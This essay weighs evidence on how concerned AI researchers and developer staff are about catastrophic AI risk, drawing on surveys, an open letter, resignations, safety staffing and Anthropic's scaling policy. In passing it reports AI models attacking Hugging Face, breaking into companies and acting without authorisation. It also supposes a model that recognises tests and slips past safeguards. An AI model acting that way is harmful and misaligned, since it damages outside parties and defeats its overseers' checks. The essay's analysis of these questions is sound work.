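Dietterich's refusal raises a different problem. If sceptics tend to decline and worried people tend to reply, the survey will exaggerate how worried the field is. In *FAQ*, a defence of her methods, Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for the topic can't have produced the result alone. This answers the concern about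 enthusiasts well, but doesn't account for people like Dietterich, who knew the survey from previous years. Even if everyone who didn't reply thought extinction impossible, 6% to 8% of the researchers invited would still put the chance at 10% or more. The true share is surely well above that, though it may be below the 41% to 51% in the table.

The 5% figure deserves less trust than the finding that many researchers don't consider the risk negligible. In another survey, from 2023, people gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median fell to 1 in 15 million, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025). Grace replies that someone who meant a tiny chance would have written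 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that only one study has found such a large effect.

These answers are also three years old. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still compared 241 language models' answers to the extinction question with the human answers from 2023.

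In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about how fast AI will improve.

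### A larger survey that found little fear

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London, seems to have found the opposite. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 replies. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, fewer than were about malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). On a separate question, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

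The two results are compatible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% expects it not to happen, and can worry more about misinformation, which is visible every day. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved, their own respondents had similar priorities. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of them. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh of the eleven by the number of people who were extremely concerned.

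The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) as separate worries. Together they could make up to 8.4% of answers, about the same as misinformation, or somewhat less if some answers fell under more than one heading. But anyone who merged those three should probably also merge malicious use with misuse, and that combined worry would still be far ahead.

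Grace considers the UCL survey weaker than hers. She puts its response rate at 4%, counting only the replies analysed, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%, counting everyone who started. Of those invited, 15% started the AI Impacts survey and 14% finished it, compared with 7.6% and 5.3% for the UCL survey. Both teams also have a point of view. AI Impacts has taken money from funders who back campaigns about existential risk, and O'Donovan and colleagues think the field of AI safety pays too much attention to speculative dangers.

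O'Donovan and colleagues have good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about first. But they didn't ask how likely respondents thought it was, so their survey can't show that the other 97% dismiss it. Karanam adds that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and in industry. This is weak evidence that working for a company does not by itself make people more or less afraid, although "industry" here covers all kinds of firms, not just AI developers.

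### Safety specialists and two small surveys

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety specialists with other researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a major machine learning conference, and 111 (10%) replied. Of these, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements, so agreement with the first is evidently a weak measure of how serious a person thinks the risks are.

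The groups differed much more on the second statement, that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The samples are tiny, with about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and fewer than 20 people from industry. Still, the gap between safety researchers and the other two groups is very large.

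Field also tested whether people knew the basic ideas of AI safety. One is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves. He writes that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, though in his detailed results 37% said they knew at least a little about it. Either way, most didn't know the idea well. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field infers that safety researchers should explain the basics better. That may help, but the pattern could also arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject, in which case teaching the others wouldn't necessarily worry them.

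Some specialists think AI is unlikely to cause human extinction. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 15 experts on existential risk gave a median chance of 4.75% that it would do so by 2100. AI experts in the same study said 3%, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, said 0.38%.

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reports a 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. GovAI invited 92 experts from AGI developers, universities and civil society, and 51 replied (55%). On average they agreed with all 50 statements about what developers should do, and 98% at least somewhat agreed that developers should test models for dangerous abilities before release and let third parties audit them. GovAI chose whom to invite, so the 98% is a share of people who already worked on such questions. The statements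 were also about good practice, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could support all of them.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest public statement by the developers' staff, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Employees of the leading companies wrote that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

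The senior signatories included:

- Anthropic: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah
- OpenAI: Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer
- Google DeepMind: Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment
- Meta: Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI division

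A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, and by September there were roughly 1,400. On the first evening, Andrew Trask, a researcher, divided the signatures by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reprints his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*:

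| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The shares of staff who signed are minimums for support, so they don't show that the other 96% disagree. At Anthropic the chief executive signed and the company endorsed the text, so it is hard to believe that nine in ten employees opposed it. Many of those who didn't sign had probably not seen it, were on holiday, or don't sign things. The total rose by 17% in five days, presumably because more people heard about the text and not because they changed their minds. For Anthropic, the signatures show only that somewhere between a tenth and all of its staff supported the request. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, since a few keen organisers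 in one office could account for much of the difference. Google DeepMind's share may be too high even as a minimum, because it counts signatures from all of Google, including the cloud business, but divides them by the number of staff at DeepMind alone.

Signing also carried little risk. OpenAI endorsed the text too, and Sam Altman said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who sign something their boss has approved may be terrified, mildly in favour or just willing to go along.

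The signatories' comments vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in.

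Nate Soares called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger. It opens with the claim that a better future "is not guaranteed", and he objected that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing would not describe it that way. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is vague but thinks this was deliberate and correct, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. If so, signing the statement is weaker evidence of fear than signing a blunter one would have been.

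A representative survey of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any other leading developer would settle much of this, but nobody seems to have published one. The nearest substitutes are the answers from industry respondents in the larger surveys. Grace says the industry respondents in her survey gave a median risk of at least 5%, but they worked for all sorts of companies. A random sample of *n* employees has a margin of error of roughly 1/√*n*, so 400 anonymous replies would measure opinion at a company to within about five percentage points, provided that nearly everyone in the sample answered. The companies could easily run such a survey, and so could an outside group with their permission.

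### What the leaders say, in numbers

In May 2023, the chief executives Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as TIME reported. Elon Musk has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

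Some current and former builders have also estimated the probability of doom, and journalists often list these estimates together as "p(doom)". Most of the estimates below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Nolan quotes Hubinger's exact words, and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Christiano's.

| Person | Chance | Outcome | Time limit |
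|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | "greater than 10 percent" | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | As high as 20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | "meaningful risk" | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "very near term" |

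These estimates cover different outcomes. The Washington Times (2026) describes Amodei's 25%, apparently the highest figure, as covering severe job disruption and dangerous misuse as well as loss of control, so he could still think extinction much less likely than Hubinger does. Hubinger's estimate is arguably the most alarming in the table because it refers to everyone dying by about 2036.

Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that typical researchers gave AI Impacts in 2022 when asked about losing control of AI. But their question set no deadline and covered permanent disempowerment as well as death. Someone who expects a 10% risk spread evenly over the next century would put the risk over the next ten years at only about 1%. Hubinger is therefore much more worried than the typical published researcher.

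Opinions outside the companies vary widely. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and that LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Marcus told Business Insider that cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks but that he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. The estimates don't come from any shared model, so they indicate how worried each person is but are nearly useless for judging how dangerous AI is.

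Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Neither drew on a survey to say what "we" or "developers" believe. Both work on safety, so they probably work with the most worried people in the company. Coxon, whose resignation prompted their posts, had also worked at OpenAI and thought its staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

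Marks also wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are consistent with this, since at least five of Anthropic's co-founders signed it, compared with about a tenth of its staff. But Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, which would produce the same pattern. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely published researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was.

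If Marks is right that senior staff are more afraid, one reason may be that they see the strongest unreleased models and the worst test results. In that case, outsiders should take their fear as a warning. Another reason may be that they were afraid from the start. Anthropic's founders set up the company partly because of such fears, while someone who joined its sales team in 2026 may just have wanted a good job. The pattern would then be a selection effect and add nothing to what the founders were saying years ago. Both explanations are probably partly true.

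### Is the fear a sales pitch?

Many people suspect that the companies talk about extinction to sell AI, because a system that might end the world sounds powerful, and that appeals to investors. The timing of the September 2026 warnings made this look plausible, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that people widely took Hubinger's post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". There is also evidence that leaders adjust what they say to suit their interests. In 2023 Altman urged senators to require licences for powerful AI, but by 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) describes his recent tone as more optimistic.

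But Altman's change of tone doesn't fit the marketing theory very well. If frightening people were good for sales, he had good reason to keep doing it as OpenAI raised more money. He seems to have toned down the warnings when they might have led to rules he didn't want. By July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, he was again talking about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". His public statements have probably understated his worry at some times and overstated it at others.

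The founders' early warnings are also hard to explain as advertising. Before their companies had anything to sell, Altman and Legg warned that AI might wipe out humanity. They might have been recruiting, since fear of AI attracted some very able people to both companies, but that would mean at least the recruits were sincere.

Coxon's case is better evidence about researchers. He wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but "express fear privately". The Next Web reports in *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. He was therefore probably not promoting the company. His account is weaker evidence about the executives, whose private remarks nobody else can check,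 and he had been at Anthropic for only about four months.

The warnings also caused trouble for the companies. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called for a halt to Anthropic's share offering until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. A company seeking publicity might accept some political risk for 150 million views, but probably not a demand to halt its share sale. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the fears as a "doom loop", but he had an interest in the matter because his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models.

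Companies have to describe their risks in the prospectus for a share offering, and Nolan suggests that these may include existential ones. A company that leaves out a danger its staff have discussed in public could be sued, so its lawyers have a reason to mention extinction whatever the executives believe. A prospectus is therefore weak evidence of how worried Amodei or Altman really is.

Companies may still choose which fears to publicise for marketing reasons. Telling customers that a model is almost too powerful to release makes it sound impressive, and Anthropic's spokesperson answered Coxon by describing "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". But Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for aligning superintelligence is hard to explain as marketing, because it doesn't help sell Claude or Anthropic's shares.

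## Staff, computing power and resignations

Many people at AI developers say they fear what they are building, but saying so requires very little sacrifice from a company. Assigning researchers or chips to alignment requires more, since they are then unavailable for the next product. Outsiders would learn a lot from knowing how each developer divides its staff and computing power, but the developers publish very little about it.

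### What counts as safety work

Safety staff are employees whose main job is to find, understand or reduce the harm that a developer's AI systems could do. Safety spending covers their pay, the computing power they use and any grants the company makes to outside safety researchers. Safety work and product work overlap, so any total depends on what one counts as safety work.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 technical staff. The table adds one kind of work at a time to the count.

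| Work counted as safety | Safety staff | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 40 | 2% |
| Plus interpretability | 60 | 3% |
| Plus tests for dangerous abilities | 90 | 4.5% |
| Plus filters against misuse | 160 | 8% |
| Plus general product testing | 300 | 15% |

The share rises from 2% to 15% without anyone changing jobs. If the company also has 2,000 people in sales, law and recruitment, a critic could divide the 40 alignment researchers by all 4,000 employees and get 1%. Both this figure and the press office's 15% would be accurate.

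The right count depends on the danger. Someone worried about criminals using a model to make a weapon should include the filters, but someone worried about an uncontrollable superintelligence should probably stop at the third row, because filters don't change a model's motives. Filters also run whenever a customer uses the model, so the computing power they use grows with sales. A company that counts them could double its "safety computing" without running any more alignment experiments.

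### What the developers disclose

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to describe their technical safety teams. It asked them to separate immediate product safety from forward-looking research and to give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once.

| Developer | Teams named | Number of staff given |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (China) | A "Safety Center" for product safety | 10+ |
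| OpenAI | Eight subteams and projects under two leaders | None |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, red team, safeguards "and more" | None |
| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | None |
| Google DeepMind | None | None |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | Did not return the survey | None |

Only Z.ai gave a number in the survey, and its team works on things like preventing jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules). The survey therefore doesn't show how many people do forward-looking research. Google DeepMind certainly has safety researchers, so its lack of an answer is evidence only about what it discloses.

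OpenAI had about 10,500 staff on LinkedIn in July 2026, so its eight subteams and projects would need an average of about 13 people each to make up 1% of the company. They may well be larger, but OpenAI hasn't said how many people work on them.

Observers can use job advertisements and research papers in place of headcounts, but both can mislead. Advertisements miss people who move within a company, such as the capabilities researchers Anthropic transferred to safety work in late 2026. Papers show only the research that a company lets its staff publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. A fall in published safety research might therefore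 mean fewer researchers or stricter approval.

Grants are easier to trace. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the company, has promised $25 billion for curing disease and for "AI resilience", and at least $1 billion of it is due within a year of March 2026. Resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. The foundation has not said how it will split the money, so alignment could get a large share or almost none.

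No leading developer regularly publishes the share of its computing power that goes to safety. But OpenAI once promised a specific share to its Superalignment team, which makes that team the best available test of a developer's priorities.

### The 20% promise

OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, under its co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's task was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over those four years.

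Lawfare, a site about law and national security, describes OpenAI's pledge as 20% of the company's computing resources and "not a trivial commitment" for a company whose main expense is computing power. The original wording promised less, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If that was 100 units, and the company used 100 units in the first year and then tripled its use every year, it would use 4,000 units over four years (100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700). The promised 20 units would be 0.5% of that total.

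In May 2024, however, Fortune reported that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI promised it. Leike resigned that month, within hours of Sutskever's announcement that he was leaving. A few days later Leike gave his reasons publicly, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI then dissolved the team.

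OpenAI had four years to keep the promise, but it dissolved the team after ten months, which made later delivery to it impossible. At an even pace, the team would have been due about 4% of the secured computing power by then (20% × 10/48), though a team on schedule would hardly have been short of computing power. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer he restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. "Safety efforts" is much broader than superintelligence alignment, so OpenAI could meet the new pledge largely with filters and product testing. It has not published figures that would let anyone check.

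The episode shows that OpenAI put products ahead of safety when both needed scarce chips, even though it had made a public commitment and one of the safety team's leaders was a co-founder. Lawfare concluded that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That conclusion goes too far, because a company can take a risk seriously and still give its chips to whichever team is about to launch something, particularly if nobody has the job of enforcing the commitment.

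Others left besides the team's two leaders. Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024 the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. He couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. Fortune got no comment from the company. Losing nearly half of a specialist group within months is unusual, even at AI companies, where turnover is high.

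Gizmodo compares leading safety work at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left a year later. The Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor to Superalignment, lasted until February 2026.

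By mid-2026 OpenAI had divided technical safety research between Johannes Heidecke, who led Safety Systems, and Mia Glaese, who led Alignment. The projects it listed for the Future of Life Institute included "Automating Alignment", which was Superalignment's central idea. The research has therefore survived in some form, and may have more people working on it than in 2023. But OpenAI no longer has a team for it with a deadline and a fixed claim on computing power.

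### Anthropic builds up and xAI runs down

Anthropic gained from the resignations at OpenAI, since Leike joined it within weeks of leaving. Its transfer of capabilities researchers in late 2026 is stronger evidence of concern for safety, because it took people away from work that makes money. But Anthropic has grown very fast, to over 5,500 staff on LinkedIn, so its safety staff could have multiplied while shrinking as a share of the company.

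Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, doesn't think the company's safety build-up was enough. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He gives no figures, but he saw the work from the inside. He also thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had no incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. A large safety staff does not guarantee safe models, and Anthropic's did not prevent its models from breaking into real companies.

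xAI was among the companies that lost senior researchers or safety leads in a wave of public resignations in February 2026, according to *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026). Five months later, the Future of Life Institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. xAI did not return the institute's survey, so it may have safety staff that the institute couldn't see. It is also unclear how large its safety team was before the resignations. Still, a company with a substantial safety team has good reason to mention it when a rating group asks.

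### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after about three years of research into training more capable models, nearly all of it at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many OpenAI staff had not really absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly (TechSpot, 2026).

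The two charges call for different remedies. If OpenAI's staff don't grasp the danger, better arguments or a frightening incident might change how they act. Anthropic's staff already grasp it, so more warnings would achieve little unless the race or their beliefs about it changed. Coxon knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. Hubinger, who had managed Benton at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but replied that the company "is trying its best". Coxon's charge could still be true, because a company can try its best in a race it should not be in.

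Coxon's job was to make models stronger, so he is a better witness to the pace of progress than to how Anthropic treated its safety teams. According to the Chinese site Huxiu's summary of a New York Magazine article, his work at first felt much like other mathematical research, with the philosophical and strategic questions left to someone else. By the end he was afraid of the model the company was about to train or, if not that one, the next.

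David Robinson was much closer to safety decisions. He wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. His main argument is about method:

1. OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response.
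2. A company that learns from failures in this way will keep having failures.
3. As systems become more capable, those failures get larger.
4. At some point the failures become too large to learn from safely.

Robinson writes that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and he gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. He leaves the fourth step implicit, but his remedy depends on it. He wants developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026).

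Redundant safeguards help a great deal if they fail independently. Three that each miss one attack in ten would together miss only one in a thousand (0.1^3). But a model that recognises when it is being tested might get past all three for the same reason, and engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands AI. Robinson's call for time is therefore more convincing than his comparison with reactors. Headcounts also leave out time. Even a hundred safety researchers can't do much if a launch is days away, and Robinson complained that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care.

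He did not blame individuals. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". If he is right, hiring more conscientious people would not fix OpenAI, because the schedule would prevent them from making good choices too.

OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Robinson, who already accepted that the company improves its safeguards after things go wrong. A stronger reply would have been that OpenAI does sometimes slow down, since it had taken steps to pause training while it investigated its models' unauthorised actions. But Nolan notes that OpenAI also told reporters it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

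### How much a resignation can show

Suppose a careful developer has 500 researchers, and each has a 1% chance per year of resigning with a public warning. The developer would average five such resignations a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99% (1 − 0.99^500). A careless developer of the same size, where each researcher's chance is 3%, would average 15. Hearing of one such resignation therefore hardly helps observers tell the two developers apart. Hearing of 15 in a year would help, provided observers knew how many researchers the developer had.

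Contented employees rarely explain publicly why they stay, so public statements overrepresent people with grievances. But some people with grievances also keep quiet. According to Huxiu, companies may make departing staff choose between criticising them freely and keeping shares they have already earned. Other employees stay even though they are not content. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on doing their own work as safely as possible. A low number of resignations could therefore reflect satisfaction, money or a belief that the race is inevitable.

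People also leave for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Brundage said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and OpenAI offered to support his work. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who resigned in February 2026, objected to advertising in ChatGPT. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of whom had left over military contracts or because they thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Counting all of these departures as "safety resignations" makes the alarm look more uniform than it is.

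Huxiu concludes from the eight interviews that these people knew about the risks when they joined, and some joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Some described managers who listened attentively, promised changes and then did nothing. Eight people chosen by a magazine can't represent thousands, but their accounts weaken the idea that people who resign have simply read something frightening and panicked.

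The details of a resignation are more useful than the resignation itself. Leike made a specific claim about computing power, and other people's accounts supported it. Robinson described a process he had been through 12 times. Coxon's claims about what his colleagues had internalised are much harder to check, though Hubinger and Marks confirmed part of what he said about Anthropic. Their support is particularly valuable because they kept their jobs there.

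### Leave or stay

A month after Coxon's resignation, Yoshua Bengio asked others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an essay for the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) addresses the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers are building increasingly capable systems that nobody knows how to control, and recent incidents show it.
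2. No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable.
3. No company and no country is ready to build such systems safely, and governments will probably not regulate them in time.
4. Safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of shipping the next model.
5. The claim that a particular company or country has to get there first does not justify going on.
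6. Safety researchers have somewhere better to go.
7. People who truly put safety first should therefore leave.

The second premise is too strict. Almost anything a large laboratory does, including Bengio's own research, carries some tiny risk of catastrophe. Bengio doesn't need a premise that strict, though, because a risk anywhere near Hubinger's estimate would be unacceptable by almost any standard.

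The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Bengio also says that the companies have given safety research a lower priority. The history of Superalignment supports him on OpenAI, but the transfer of researchers that Anthropic announced after he wrote is evidence against his claim about that company. Even if safety teams don't slow the race, they may still make its products less dangerous. Anthropic's experiments after the break-ins suggested that more alignment training reduced the reasoning errors that led to them.

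To support the sixth premise, Bengio cites LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he writes that it lacks time and people. He is therefore also recruiting. That doesn't make him wrong, but LawZero's budget is small compared with those of the companies he wants people to leave, and it may not cover experiments on models as capable as theirs.

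Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Someone has to study the strongest models before release, which outsiders usually can't do, and someone has to notice when things go wrong. Benton reports that former colleagues also worry that less conscientious people would replace them if they left.

If a safety researcher leaves and the company hires someone 80% as effective, its safety work loses only a fifth of the researcher's contribution, and the researcher can do useful work elsewhere. If the company hires nobody, it loses the whole contribution. For a researcher who makes models stronger, leaving does more good if the company hires nobody, because the unfilled vacancy slows the race. Bengio's argument is therefore much more persuasive for people in Coxon's job than for people in Hubinger's,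 although an appeal to those who "truly prioritize safety" will mostly reach the second group.

Departures can also change a company by changing the mix of views among those who stay. Suppose 40 of the 100 people on a safety team would object to a dangerous launch, and 20 of those 40 resign in protest. The share of objectors then falls from 40% to 25% (20 of the remaining 80), and the team puts up less resistance to the next dangerous launch.

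Some people have found a position between staying and leaving. Leike left OpenAI but continued doing alignment research at a rival, which Bengio would presumably not count as leaving. Benton went to METR, which has since assessed Anthropic from the inside, so leaving a developer no longer has to mean losing the ability to examine its models. Benton argues that the public won't support restraint while only the companies can see what is happening. But outside evaluators need the companies' permission to examine models and to publish some of the evidence, and there are few such jobs.

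Coxon raised an option besides quitting. According to Nolan, he asked his colleagues whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". Staff who make such demands together have more power than those who resign one at a time, because a company can replace one researcher but not a whole department. OpenAI's employees showed this in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. No developer's staff have yet made a comparable threat over safety.

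## Promises, company structure and political positions

Developers have promised to restrain themselves even without threats from their staff. The best evidence of their conduct is what they do when keeping a promise, obeying a board or supporting a law would mean losing time, money or control.

### A safety framework in operation

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. For biological and chemical weapons, it works roughly like this:

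1. Anthropic names a threat, in this case somebody using a model to make a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
2. It sets a threshold. A model crosses this one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
3. Researchers test how much the model knows and how much it helps.
4. If the model is over the threshold, Anthropic applies safeguards. These include filters on dangerous requests, checks on who gets wider access, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model.
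5. Every three to six months, staff write a risk report that weighs the remaining danger against the benefits.
6. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the report justifies going ahead. Anthropic then publishes it with some passages removed.

The framework has changed what Anthropic does. In May 2025 the company switched on its stricter safeguards without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. But the testing step is weak, as Anthropic (2026) admitted when explaining its latest rewrite of the policy. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available before the results arrive. Anthropic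 treats this uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards, but a less cautious developer could adopt the same framework and use the uncertainty to justify delaying them.

The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for up to five times what they cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and looked likely to accelerate further. If bigger computers and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

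Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, AI tools that only maintain the pace of progress don't count. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI, and AI tools double it, the overall speed is unchanged and the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may continue without accelerating. That is defensible, but Anthropic keeps revising a threshold that is supposed to restrain it.

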